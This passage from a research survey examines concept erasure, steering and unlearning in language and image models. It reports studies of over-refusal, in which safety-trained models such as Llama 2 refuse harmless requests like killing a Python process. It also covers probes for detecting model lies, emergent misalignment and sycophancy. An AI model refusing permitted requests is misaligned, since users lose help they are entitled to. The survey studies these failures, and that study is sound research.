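The researchers' alternative, TC-LEACE, erases the concept's average difference within each context but not the association between concept and context. Fitting it requires labels for both concept and context, but it applies the same fixed edit to every activation. For a yes/no concept in two contexts, it removes at most two directions. In the made-up example, it would leave the first entry unchanged and set the second to 0.8 for every "bank" in news and 0.2 for every "bank" in travel, so nothing would distinguish a lender from a riverside within either genre. On the X-rays, it raised the linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis to 0.865, while conditional leakage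 stayed about the same as with LEACE, at 0.767.

TC-LEACE, by design, does not provide the overall guarantee, so a probe that isn't given the genre could still predict that a "bank" in a news-like activation is a lender. In a second test, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, TC-LEACE did less damage than LEACE to the information the researchers wanted to keep, but only when the two attributes were strongly associated. For the most weakly associated pairs it did slightly more damage, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. On these photographs, LEACE left more than 90% of the original conditional leakage, again mostly in nonlinear form.

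For language models, the right guarantee depends on the purpose of the edit. Hiding a topic from a probe that covers all kinds of text requires equal averages overall, but if the aim is to stop the model from separating two senses of "bank" within news, the averages must be equal within news.

### The cost of perfect erasure

All these guarantees concern linear predictors. *Perfect erasure* would leave nothing for any predictor to find. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive it. If X is the original activation, Z the edited one and C the concept, then

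I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | C)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the edited activation keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once we know the concept.

Suppose "bank" and "banks" can each refer to lenders or riversides, giving four equally likely activations and two bits of information. One bit is the sense and the other is the number, singular or plural. An edit that deletes the sense can therefore keep at most one bit. It can reach this limit by sending both singular activations to one point and both plural activations to another.

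Suppose half of the lenders are plural but only 10% of the riversides are. A plural is then evidence for lenders, so an edit that fully preserves the singular/plural distinction also leaves some information about the sense. Perfectly erasing the sense would therefore also blur the difference between singular and plural. The limit falls too, to about 0.73 bits. The paper's simplest construction pairs up the activations of the two groups one to one. It no longer works here because it needs the probabilities within each group to be the same up to reordering, and 50/50 and 90/10 are different.

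The paper also assumes finitely many activations, none of which can occur both with and without the concept. *MUtE* (2026) points out that real activations are continuous and that those with the concept overlap with those without it, so the exact construction is an idealisation. In tests on synthetic data that met the assumptions, LEACE kept much of the original information but left the concept readable. Earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept better but lost far more of the other information.

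Image generators face a similar trade-off. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that when a concept is entangled with its neighbours, no method can both erase it perfectly and preserve them perfectly. Results for 13 methods were consistent with the predicted limit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested an eraser on activations in which one part depended on the concept to an adjustable degree. As the dependence grew, that part gradually became harder to recover, while the parts independent of the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable.

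## Does a direction keep its meaning from one context to another?

The formulas so far use the same direction for a concept in every context. If the direction changes, a vector fitted on one kind of text may miss the concept in another. The size of the error depends on whether the direction flips or rotates.

### Flips and rotations

Suppose a researcher fits a unit vector v to a concept in one context, but the model represents the same concept along a different unit vector, v′, in a second context. Let c be the cosine between them. Removing v leaves 1 − c² of the squared length of v′. Adding v to steer the model moves the activation along v′ by only c times the intended amount.

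| Cosine between v and v′ | Squared length left after removal | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | as intended |
| 0.58 | 66% | 58% of the intended amount |
| 0 | 100% | none |
| −1 | 0% | reversed |

If a concept's directions in two contexts have a cosine of −1, the direction has flipped. Steering toward the concept with the direction from one context then pushes the model away from it in the other, but removal still works, because x − (v·x)v is the same for v and −v. Neither method works if the direction rotates by 90 degrees. Flips can also make a direction hard to find, as in the earlier example where equal and opposite contributions cancelled and LEACE had nothing to remove.

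### Factuality over a conversation

The best-known case of an apparent flip is the factuality direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted in Gemma 3. They track it through a conversation using a *margin*, which is the probe's score for the factual answer to each question minus its score for the non-factual answer, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores non-factual answers higher overall.

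In the first test, the user announces that it is "opposite day", and the conversation continues with two questions that are answered falsely, for example by saying that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe may have been tracking the answer the situation called for rather than the true one.

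To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelling the true answer as factual. They then replayed two conversations that other models or people had written. One was about a model's consciousness, and the other was about chakras and ended with the model declaring itself a god.

The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while accuracy on general facts was still 95%. Reversing the sign of the direction late in the conversation would not have fixed the probe, because it still classified general facts correctly with the original sign.

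Several other tests suggest that the changes depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the model criticised its own claims at the end of the chakra conversation, the margin partly recovered. Science fiction stories that the user openly asked for had a much weaker effect. Model size also mattered, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed somewhat less than the 27-billion one and the 4-billion one hardly changed.

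For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction just before the answer, where it predicts whether the answer is yes. Adding this direction pushed the model toward yes when there was no earlier conversation and also after the consciousness conversation, but it pushed the model toward no after the chakra conversation. A researcher who had checked only the consciousness conversation would have thought the direction was reliable.

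A negative margin doesn't prove that a direction has exactly reversed. Suppose the probe reads the first entry of the activation, and the difference between a factual and a non-factual answer starts as (1, 0). If the conversation changes this difference to (−1, 0), removing the first entry still deletes it entirely. If the difference becomes (−0.2, 1), the margin is also negative, but removing the first entry leaves 96% of the difference's squared length. To tell these cases apart, one could fit a new direction late in the conversation and measure its angle to the old one.

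### How much depends on the probe

Some apparent changes in a direction may come from the examples used to fit it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing truth and deception probes on three models, including the same Gemma 3 model. The models answered questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed when the researchers put true and false answers under the same character's instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the character.

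The researchers built further tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores two answers, "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that prefers "[11]" is tracking whether the answer follows instructions. In another test, earlier examples make false answers more likely than true ones. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

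A new linear probe passed all of them and separated true from false answers best overall. It was trained on elementary facts, plus examples in which answers conflicted with instructions. One direction can therefore work across quite different contexts if its training examples separate the concept from what usually accompanies it. A finance direction fitted only on news articles could partly track news style and so fail in the same way as the older probes.

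Better training data may not solve the whole problem. Lampinen and colleagues took a similar precaution by including opposite-day examples, and their probe still classified the chakra answers the wrong way round. The new probe passed tests with instructions and short contexts, which may be easier than a long conversation.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play has little effect on how models represent truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and measured how its activations represented claims that were false but widely believed at the time, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the model on 300 in-character answers raised these claims by only 0.05. Prompting also changed what the model said much more than how it represented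 truth.

It is unclear why Sturgeon and colleagues got a different result from Lampinen and colleagues. The placement of the claims is probably not the main reason. Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put it in the model's answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues' results barely changed when they tried the other arrangement. The two studies also used different models, and a long conversation may affect a model differently from a description of a character.

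Sturgeon and colleagues did find a rotation after training that produced *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly much more widely. This training moved falsehoods about historical atrocities up by 0.28 on the same scale. At one layer, the cosine between truth probes fitted to the ordinary and the misaligned model was about 0.58. If this reflects a real change in the truth direction, removing the old direction would leave 66% of the new one's squared length.

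Part of the angle may be noise, since probes fitted to different samples of the same questions also differ somewhat. The rotation also came from changing the model's weights rather than its context. Still, anyone who trains a model further after finding a direction should probably check the direction again.

### How context moves words

Truth may be an especially changeable concept, because playing a role often involves saying things that aren't true. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context changes the activations of ordinary words in 23 models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed about 1,000 words after a neutral phrase, then after phrases that emphasise one aspect, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving". For each word, they subtracted the activation after the neutral phrase from the activation after each of the other phrases.

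A typical one of these differences was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, depending on the model and layer. The angle would be zero if context had the same effect on every word and close to 90 degrees if the directions were random, so the words did share part of the shift. At the measured angles, projecting out the average direction would still leave 37–58% of a difference's squared length.

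Hu and colleagues found that the variation was systematic. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, and the pattern of movements in one model helped predict movements in another. An edit could in principle use such patterns to adjust its direction for each word, though the study didn't test this.

Context can also give a word a new role. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged familiar words in a ring, in an order unrelated to their meanings, and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of neighbouring pairs. At layer 6, the model's representations of "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as the words' meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of a ring, matching the arrangement used to make the list. A direction that groups fruits together in ordinary text might not do so in this context.

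The days of the week behaved differently. When Park and colleagues gave them a new order in context, the ring for the usual order remained in the two largest principal components. A ring for the new order appeared in the third and fourth, and with enough examples the model's predictions followed the new order. Removing the first two components would therefore leave the new order in place.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that common tools for interpreting models neglect such changes. An SAE's training objective treats each token as independent of the others. But in real text, the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Activations also occupied more dimensions later in a text. A direction fitted on short examples may therefore describe only part of what the model represents after several pages.

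This matters for ambiguous words, such as "man" in "The old man the boat". It looks like a noun, but the words after it show that it is a verb. When Lubana and colleagues grouped the sentence's words by the similarity of their SAE features, the grouping reflected the misleading reading, "the old man".

*Temporal Feature Analysis*, an alternative to SAEs, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can predict and a part that is new. The predictable part grouped the words correctly. This suggests that the model represented the right reading in a form that the SAE features didn't capture, but it doesn't show that removing the predictable part would delete only that reading.

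### When a direction changes the output

A direction can affect the output differently in two contexts even if it stays in the same place. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculate how much a small step along v raises the probability of words that express a concept:

change ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here p lists the probability the model gives each possible next token. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The Jacobian matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the tokens' scores before softmax. The standard deviation σ_p and the correlation Corr_p give more weight to more likely tokens.

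The first factor, *capacity*, measures how much the step changes the scores relative to one another. Raising every score by the same amount would have no effect, because softmax would cancel it. The second factor, *responsiveness*, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words before the step, so it is small when those words are very unlikely or almost certain. The third factor, *alignment*, is positive if the step favours the concept's words and negative if it favours other words.

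For example, suppose words about finance have a total probability of 20%, and a step of length one along v raises each of their scores by one and leaves all other scores unchanged. Capacity and responsiveness are both 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the product of the three is 0.16. A step of 0.1 raises the probability of finance words by about 1.6 percentage points. If the same step lowers their scores by the same amount in another context, alignment is −1 and their probability falls by about 1.6 points.

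Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Capacity was concentrated in about 23 to 47 dimensions out of several thousand, and these dimensions varied with context. When they steered with ordinary mean differences, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept's words less likely.

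They also calculated the best direction for promoting each concept in each of eight contexts separately. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept from different contexts were nearly at right angles to each other. They then took the best direction from one context and measured its alignment in another, as a fraction of what the second context's own best direction achieved. This fraction averaged below 0.1 in early layers and never more than 0.4 in later ones.

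A concept's best directions in two contexts can differ greatly even when a single direction works in both. Suppose the concept's words respond to an activation's dot product with (1, 3, 0) in one context and with (1, 0, 3) in another. The cosine between these vectors is only 0.1. But (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.32 with each, so it promotes the concept in both contexts, and in each context it works better than the other context's best direction.

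*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors made from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. The low transfer between contexts is therefore strong evidence against a single best direction, but weaker evidence that no single direction is useful across contexts.

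Shafran and Geva used their analysis to build *causal probes*. They averaged capacity over many contexts, found the dimensions where it was highest, and trained each probe to use only those dimensions. They scored steering by combining how well the text expressed the concept with how fluent it was. With 128 dimensions, the median score was 17% higher than with ordinary probes in Llama and 118% higher in Gemma. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, causal probes often steered no better than mean differences, which are much simpler to compute.

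These experiments added directions, but the formula also applies to small removals. Removal changes an activation by −(v·x)v, so its effect on the concept's words is about −(v·x) times the product of the three factors. If a context reverses both the sign of v·x and the alignment, so that later layers also use the direction the opposite way, removal still makes those words less likely. If it reverses only one of them, removal makes those words *more* likely.

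The transfer results also come from neutral contexts, where the text didn't express the concept. Removal matters most in texts that do express it, and the directions might be more similar there.

### Features that survive a change of context

The strongest evidence for stable features comes from Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*. They passed each token in a model's vocabulary through the model by itself and kept only the sign of each entry in its activation. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they took about 50 example words and selected the entries whose signs best distinguished those words from the rest of the vocabulary. A token's score for the concept is the fraction of these entries that have the expected sign.

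Features found this way, from words with no context, also detected the same concepts in running text. The average AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 across four models. About 42% of the entries changed sign in context, but these were mostly entries with small values that the features didn't use.

Nalagatla and colleagues also tested ambiguous words. In a test like theirs, a finance feature should give "bank" a higher score near "loan" than near "river". The score was higher in the matching context in 69–83% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that one fixed feature can detect differences in sense. But each model had only 40 to 70 cases, and the average difference in score was 0.015 to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fixed cutoff for "finance" could easily put both uses of "bank" on the same side.

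The features are also patterns of signs across many entries, rather than single directions. Counting matching signs ignores the size of each entry, which affects a projection. So the result shows that a model keeps stable information about a concept across contexts, but it doesn't show that projecting out one vector would delete that information.

### Reading a concept and causing it

Nalagatla and colleagues measured how well a feature detects a concept, while Shafran and Geva measured how well a direction makes the model express one. Their results are compatible, since a model could represent "finance" in much the same way everywhere but use that representation differently depending on what it has to write next.

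Nalagatla and colleagues found that how well an entry detected a concept was almost unrelated to how well it made the model write about that concept, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Reversing the signs that detected a concept made its words less likely, but only when the researchers reversed hundreds of them at the right depth. In a 64-layer Qwen model, this worked at layer 60 but not at layer 48, although detection worked about equally well at both. They suggest that the later layers rebuilt the concept from earlier words, as they might after a concept is removed at an early layer.

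A model may also make little use of a representation that researchers can read. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with new arrangements of words in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models' activations again came to match each arrangement. The models chose valid next words when they continued the list of words directly, but often failed to when the list was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a reply. Their activations matched the arrangement equally well in both cases. Removing the new arrangement from such a model might change a probe's results without much changing the model's replies.

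Even when a model separates two meanings, an intervention may affect both. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with a user because the user is right from agreeing just to comply. The model represented the two kinds of agreement in different subspaces, but steering with a vector computed from both could not target one alone, as with the earlier direction averaged over two senses of a word. According to the paper, editing individual attention heads might separate them better, so the problem may be specific to the residual stream.

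*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) distinguishes concept vectors, which detect what a mathematical text is about, from *writing vectors*, which make a model write a particular word, such as "induction". Removing a concept's writing vector from newly written tokens lowered the rate at which the model wrote the word by 0.33 to 0.41, compared with removing another concept's writing vector. The text stayed coherent and still expressed the idea without using the word. The removal would therefore look successful in a test that only counts the word "induction".

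## What happens to a word's other meanings when one topic is removed?

Removing lending from a model could cause *same-word damage*, which is harm to another meaning of the same word. For example, it could harm the river sense of "bank", which shares almost no meaning with lending. It could also cause *neighbour damage*, which is harm to a related concept such as insurance, which shares some meaning with lending but has its own word. Same-word damage can come from a shared word form and neighbour damage from shared parts of meaning, so an edit could cause one without the other.

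Most of the evidence on both comes from unlearning by training, where researchers adjust a model's weights until it stops giving certain answers, and little comes from projecting out a direction. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that the term covers methods with very different aims, and that a method designed to block answers can pass standard tests without removing the influence of the training data.

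The results apply only in part to directional removal. Projection uses the same direction v for every word, whereas training can change many layers, so a trained model can learn an abrupt rule, such as writing nonsense whenever a certain word appears, or an exception for certain contexts. The damage after training is therefore a poor guide to the damage after projection. The risk from badly chosen examples carries over better, since both methods depend on examples to specify what to remove.

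### Forgetting the Challenger disaster

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested for both kinds of damage with SUITE, a collection of questions for training and testing unlearning. One of its four topics is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The researchers listed 25 facts for the model to forget, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and wrote several kinds of question that the model should still answer:

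- *Lexical* questions use terms from the topic in other contexts. They ask about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench, or which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to repeat.
- Questions about the shuttle itself avoid the disaster, for example by asking when it first flew.
- *Syntactic* questions copy the form of a question about the disaster but change the subject, for example to Usain Bolt's time in the 100 metres.
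- General-knowledge questions cover unrelated subjects.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on a narrower dataset that imitated an older benchmark. It contained direct questions about the Challenger disaster, whose answers the model should forget, and questions about related topics, whose answers it should retain. Only the questions about the disaster contained the word "Challenger".

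They compared six methods. GradDiff makes the original answers less likely while training the model on correct answers to the questions it should still answer. NPO treats the original answers as undesirable, and PDU treats balancing forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and JensUn++, the researchers' improved version, trains it to give a full refusal. RMU trains the model to move its activations for the unwanted topic toward a random vector at an intermediate layer.

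The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Lexical | General knowledge | Syntactic | The shuttle itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 86 | 36 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 42 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| RMU | 56 | 84 | 34 | 0 |
| NPO | 58 | 85 | 26 | 16 |
| JensUn | 64 | 88 | 24 | 0 |
| PDU | 64 | 87 | 20 | 12 |
| JensUn++ | 70 | 87 | 36 | 0 |

GradDiff had the largest fall on lexical questions, but it also lost 22 points on general knowledge and 30 on syntactic questions. Much of its damage therefore had little to do with shared words. RMU is better evidence of damage from shared words because it lost 14 points on lexical questions and only two on each of the other controls. The test had about 50 lexical questions, so the six-point losses for JensUn and PDU are three questions each, too few to conclude much from.

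Every method lowered scores more on questions about the shuttle itself than on the lexical questions. The shuttle questions use "Challenger" in the same sense as the questions about the disaster, so the damage is to a neighbouring topic rather than to another meaning of the word. After JensUn++, the model's lexical score was unchanged, but it could no longer answer any of the shuttle questions and refused when asked for the year of the first flight.

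### A trigger for one spelling

Peleg and colleagues tested ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", each with the word capitalized and then in lower case. The RMU model wrote gibberish in response to all ten when the word was capitalized, but gave plausible, though often wrong, answers when it was in lower case. For example, when asked which American company makes the muscle car called "Challenger", it repeated fragments such as "in the year", but it correctly answered "Dodge" when the question used "challenger".

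Changing the spelling did not change that question's meaning, so the RMU model was responding to the word form. The model still contained knowledge about the car but could not use it when the word was capitalized. This failure shows only partly in the lexical score of 56%, because "Challenger" is just one of the ten terms that the lexical questions cover.

A trigger tied to the word would also explain why RMU failed to remove the model's knowledge of the disaster. On direct questions, which name the Challenger, the share of facts the model revealed fell from 92% to 4%. When the researchers added indirect questions, which describe the disaster without naming it, the share rose to 80%. The edit therefore blocked harmless questions that contained the word but missed questions about the disaster that didn't use it.

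The word affected the other methods less consistently. JensUn inserted "No" into six of its ten answers to the capitalized questions and two of its answers to the lower-case ones. NPO's answers were usually fluent, but it twice mentioned the disaster in response to unrelated questions. GradDiff's answers were often incoherent with either spelling, while PDU and JensUn++ gave fluent answers throughout.

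Projecting out one direction would not normally separate gibberish from good answers so sharply. But a difference of means fitted to the same data would include the word form, as in the earlier example of lenders' banks and cooking, so removing it would also affect questions about cars and trenches.

The experiment is an imperfect test of word senses. The shuttle, the trench and the car are different things that share a name rather than senses of one word, and a question about the letters in "Challenger" doesn't depend on its meaning. The detailed comparison also covers only one topic and one small model.

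### Training on the word's other uses

The full SUITE training data adds lexical and syntactic questions, questions about the shuttle itself, and more ways of asking about the disaster. With this data, GradDiff's average score on everything it was supposed to keep rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. PDU's score rose from 39.5% to 46.8%, and NPO's fell from 40.8% to 39.8%.

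Peleg and colleagues then used the full data to remove all four topics one after another. The five methods tested, which did not include RMU, had lexical scores between 60.5% and 67.5% on Llama, close to the original 64%. Scores on the facts nearest to the removed topics fell from 44% to between 17% and 39%. Better training data therefore seems to prevent most of the damage to other uses of the same words, but much of the damage to the nearest facts remains.

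It is less clear that the lexical questions caused the improvement. On the Challenger topic, JensUn++ scored 68% on lexical questions when the researchers left only those questions out of its training, and 62% when they included them. They suggest that questions about the shuttle already show the model the word "Challenger" in text it should keep. JensUn++ was also a poor choice for this check, because its lexical score had not dropped with the narrower data. Leaving the lexical questions out of NPO's training would have been more informative.

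JensUn++ may avoid same-word damage partly because of how it handles the questions to keep. It penalises any change in the model's output probabilities on them, rather than training the model on correct answers. On the questions to forget, it trains the model to refuse, either immediately or after part of the original answer. It also pairs each question to forget with a similar question to keep, so that the model has to rely on content rather than the form of the question. The two goals share one loss:

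total loss = λ_f × α × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss

The constants λ_f and λ_r set the balance between forgetting and keeping. The factor α is the size of the retain loss's gradient divided by that of the forget loss's, which stops the larger gradient from dominating training. After JensUn++ removed all four topics from Llama, the share of facts that at least one question could draw out fell from 95% to 3%. The average score on questions the model should still answer fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%.

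This success probably carries over to directional removal less well than RMU's failure does. A model can learn from training to refuse when "Challenger" comes with "disaster" and to answer when it comes with "Deep". A fixed projection removes the same direction v in both cases. Better examples could remove the word form from v, but they couldn't make v depend on the next word.

### Refusals of harmless questions

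Safety training gives further evidence that models can tie harm to word forms. It is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, but the model may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. A well-known example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. Two of its words are ambiguous, since "kill" can also mean ending a life and a python is also a snake. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that judged a version of this question unsafe and refused to help.

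*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, including 25 with homonyms, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 28% of the homonym questions and partly refused another 24% when it had its original system prompt (standing instructions added before the user's question). Without that prompt, it fully refused 8% and partly refused another 8%. GPT-4 refused none. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words or phrases.

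These results are from 2023, and GPT-4's score shows that failure on homonyms was avoidable even then. Llama 2 sometimes refused despite evidently understanding the word's harmless meaning. When asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, it first declined to suggest anything harmful and then recommended ways to pass the time. It also fully refused 24 of 25 questions that set violent or criminal acts in a safe context, such as a video game, although it mostly recognised the context. The words in those questions often keep their usual meaning, so confusion between senses can't fully explain the refusals.

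In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) study how safety training produces these refusals. They removed only the harmful intent from harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They call the harmless remainder a *refusal trigger*. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused under 4% of these harmless requests. After training on a mixture of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary questions paired with helpful answers, it refused 71%.

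The researchers then rewrote the triggers to be less and less like the originals. Rewording them while keeping the main details hardly changed the refusal rate, but removing most of the details lowered it to 45%. If the model had been reacting only to exact words, the rewording should have changed the rate more. The model seems to have also associated refusal with the content of whole requests.

Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the activations of a safety-trained Llama 2. They compared harmless test questions with the triggers by taking the cosine between their last-token activations, averaged over layer 15 and above. The questions the model refused had higher cosines with their most similar triggers than the questions it answered did. This is a correlation, and it concerns whole questions. A high cosine could come from shared words, a shared topic or a similar sentence structure,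 so the result doesn't show what a single ambiguous word contributes.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation based on training itself. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

The score K is high when changing a model's weights to affect its answer to one prompt also affects its answer to another. K plays a role in training similar to the one that the cosine between directions plays in removal. Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes stayed relatively high throughout safety training. In three Qwen and Llama models, the refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together, and the rate for look-alikes passed 20%.

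These experiments add a behaviour rather than remove a concept, so they don't measure damage from erasure. But they suggest that a direction fitted to harmful requests could have the same flaw as one fitted to the Challenger data. In that case, removing it would change "kill" in questions about software.

### Erasing "cat" from an image generator

The most detailed evidence of damage to related concepts comes from models that generate images from text. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark for testing how erasing one concept affects related ones. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and used a separate model, CLIP, to classify the resulting images. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP recognised as the requested animal after each method erased "cat".

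| Method | Cat | Kitten | Lynx | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 75 | 94 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 69 | 90 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 12 | 27 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 69 | 86 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 74 | 99 |

The score for lynxes fell to between 12% and 75%, depending on the method, and the score for tigers fell to between 27% and 99%. The scores for houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% with every method, so the methods mostly damaged concepts similar to cats.

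The "kitten" column helps explain some of the variation. Receler erased kittens almost completely but also did by far the most damage to lynxes and tigers. AdvUnlearn left tigers almost untouched but still produced recognisable kittens 87% of the time. Part of its apparent precision probably came from erasing the word "cat" more thoroughly than the concept. A benchmark that tested only "cat" and "tiger" would have rated it too highly.

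Amara and colleagues also tried adding similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the list of concepts that an erasure method should preserve. This partly restored those animals, but cats began to reappear as the list grew. Some distortions remained in images of the protected animals.

UCE is probably the closest of the five to directional removal, because it calculates a linear change to the weights instead of training the model over many steps. It changes the layers that bring the text prompt into the image, so that their output for "cat" resembles their output for an empty prompt. Across ten target concepts, UCE did the least damage to visually similar ones, whose average score fell from 85.0% to 82.7%. But it left the erased concepts recognisable in 41.8% of images.

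That result may depend on erasing one concept at a time. In a test that erased five kinds of object together, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that UCE erased its targets well but did poorly at preserving synonyms of the concepts it was meant to keep. *HOSE* (2026), which projects directions out of text embeddings, also acknowledges that related concepts may share directions and interact when a user erases several at once.

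### Few tests of true homonyms

EraseBench includes "mouse" and "seal" among its targets, but the related concepts it tests are other animals, such as hamsters and walruses. It has no prompts for a computer mouse or a wax seal. Adding a few would test whether erasing the animal also damages the word's other meanings. There seems to be no erasure benchmark built on homonyms, for either images or text.

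The closest evidence comes from a small experiment in *Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022). When a prompt contains an ambiguous word such as "bat", image generators sometimes draw both a baseball bat and the animal. White and Cotterell proposed that this happens because the model's text encoder represents "bat" as a sum of its meanings, like the fixed word vectors described earlier. They wrote sets of matching prompts, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They estimated a direction for each sense from the differences between the vectors for "bat", and made it perpendicular to the vectors for the other sense.

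To get a baseball bat, they removed the component of "bat" that lay in the plane of the two directions, then added back a component for the baseball sense at right angles to the animal sense. The edited prompts produced the chosen sense. The same method worked for "bass", which can be a fish or an instrument.

This is encouraging evidence that a linear edit can separate two senses, but it doesn't test removal alone, because the edit also adds the wanted sense. It changes one word in one prompt, so it can't show whether erasing the animal sense from the whole model would leave the baseball sense intact. Ait Hou and Hwa came closer to testing removal in text models when they switched off neurons selective for one sense and measured predictions for both.

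White and Cotterell also found a possible reason why removing one concept can damage similar ones. They averaged the text encodings for pairs of dissimilar things, such as "elephant" and "snow". For the pairs they report, about 42% of the images generated from these averages contained both things. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal. They suggest that similar concepts share part of the representation space, while dissimilar ones may lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If so, the two senses of "bat" may be easier to separate than a cat and a lynx, provided that the direction for each sense leaves out the word form.

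To test directional removal for this problem, researchers could project out the animal sense of "bat" on every prompt, then ask separately for baseball bats, owls and houses. If only baseball bats got worse, the edit would have damaged the word's other meaning, and if only owls got worse, it would have damaged a related concept. If houses also got worse, the damage would be more general, as it was with GradDiff. Researchers have compared directional removal with narrower edits in language models, as a later section describes, but not with a set of homonyms like this.

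## Can harmful and harmless uses of the same meaning be separated?

Labelling the sense of "kill" is enough to tell "kill a Python process" from "kill a person". But "chemical synthesis" means the same thing in a school lesson and in a plot to poison someone, so no sense label can separate the two uses. Chemical synthesis is a *dual-use concept*, a single meaning with both harmful and harmless uses.

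Harmful and harmless uses of the same meaning differ in purpose, which often can't be identified from any single word. A question about which laboratory chemicals must never be mixed could come from a teacher writing safety rules or from someone planning an attack. The rest of the request may make the purpose clear, but sometimes nothing in the text does.

In a made-up example, let S and H be perpendicular directions of equal length, with S for chemical synthesis and H for harmful purpose, so that the lesson is S and the plot is S + H. Subtracting the average for unrelated text from the average for plots gives S + H, and removing that direction removes half of the lesson's squared length. Subtracting the average for lessons instead gives H alone. Removing H leaves the lesson unchanged, but it also leaves the chemistry in the plot. Both uses need the same knowledge, unlike the "bank" example,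 where the unwanted knowledge belonged to one sense. If a direction like H exists, it is more useful for detecting when to withhold the chemistry than as something to delete.

### Sixty-eight dual-use concepts

The Challenger tests checked whether a model could keep other uses of a word, while the benchmark Kale and Harris (2026) introduced in *ConceptGuard* checks whether a model can keep harmless uses of the same concept. They started from a public collection of harmful prompts with answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a concept, leaving out inherently malicious topics such as bioterrorism, and then wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept. After filtering, they had 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, of which cybersecurity was the largest, with 302 pairs.

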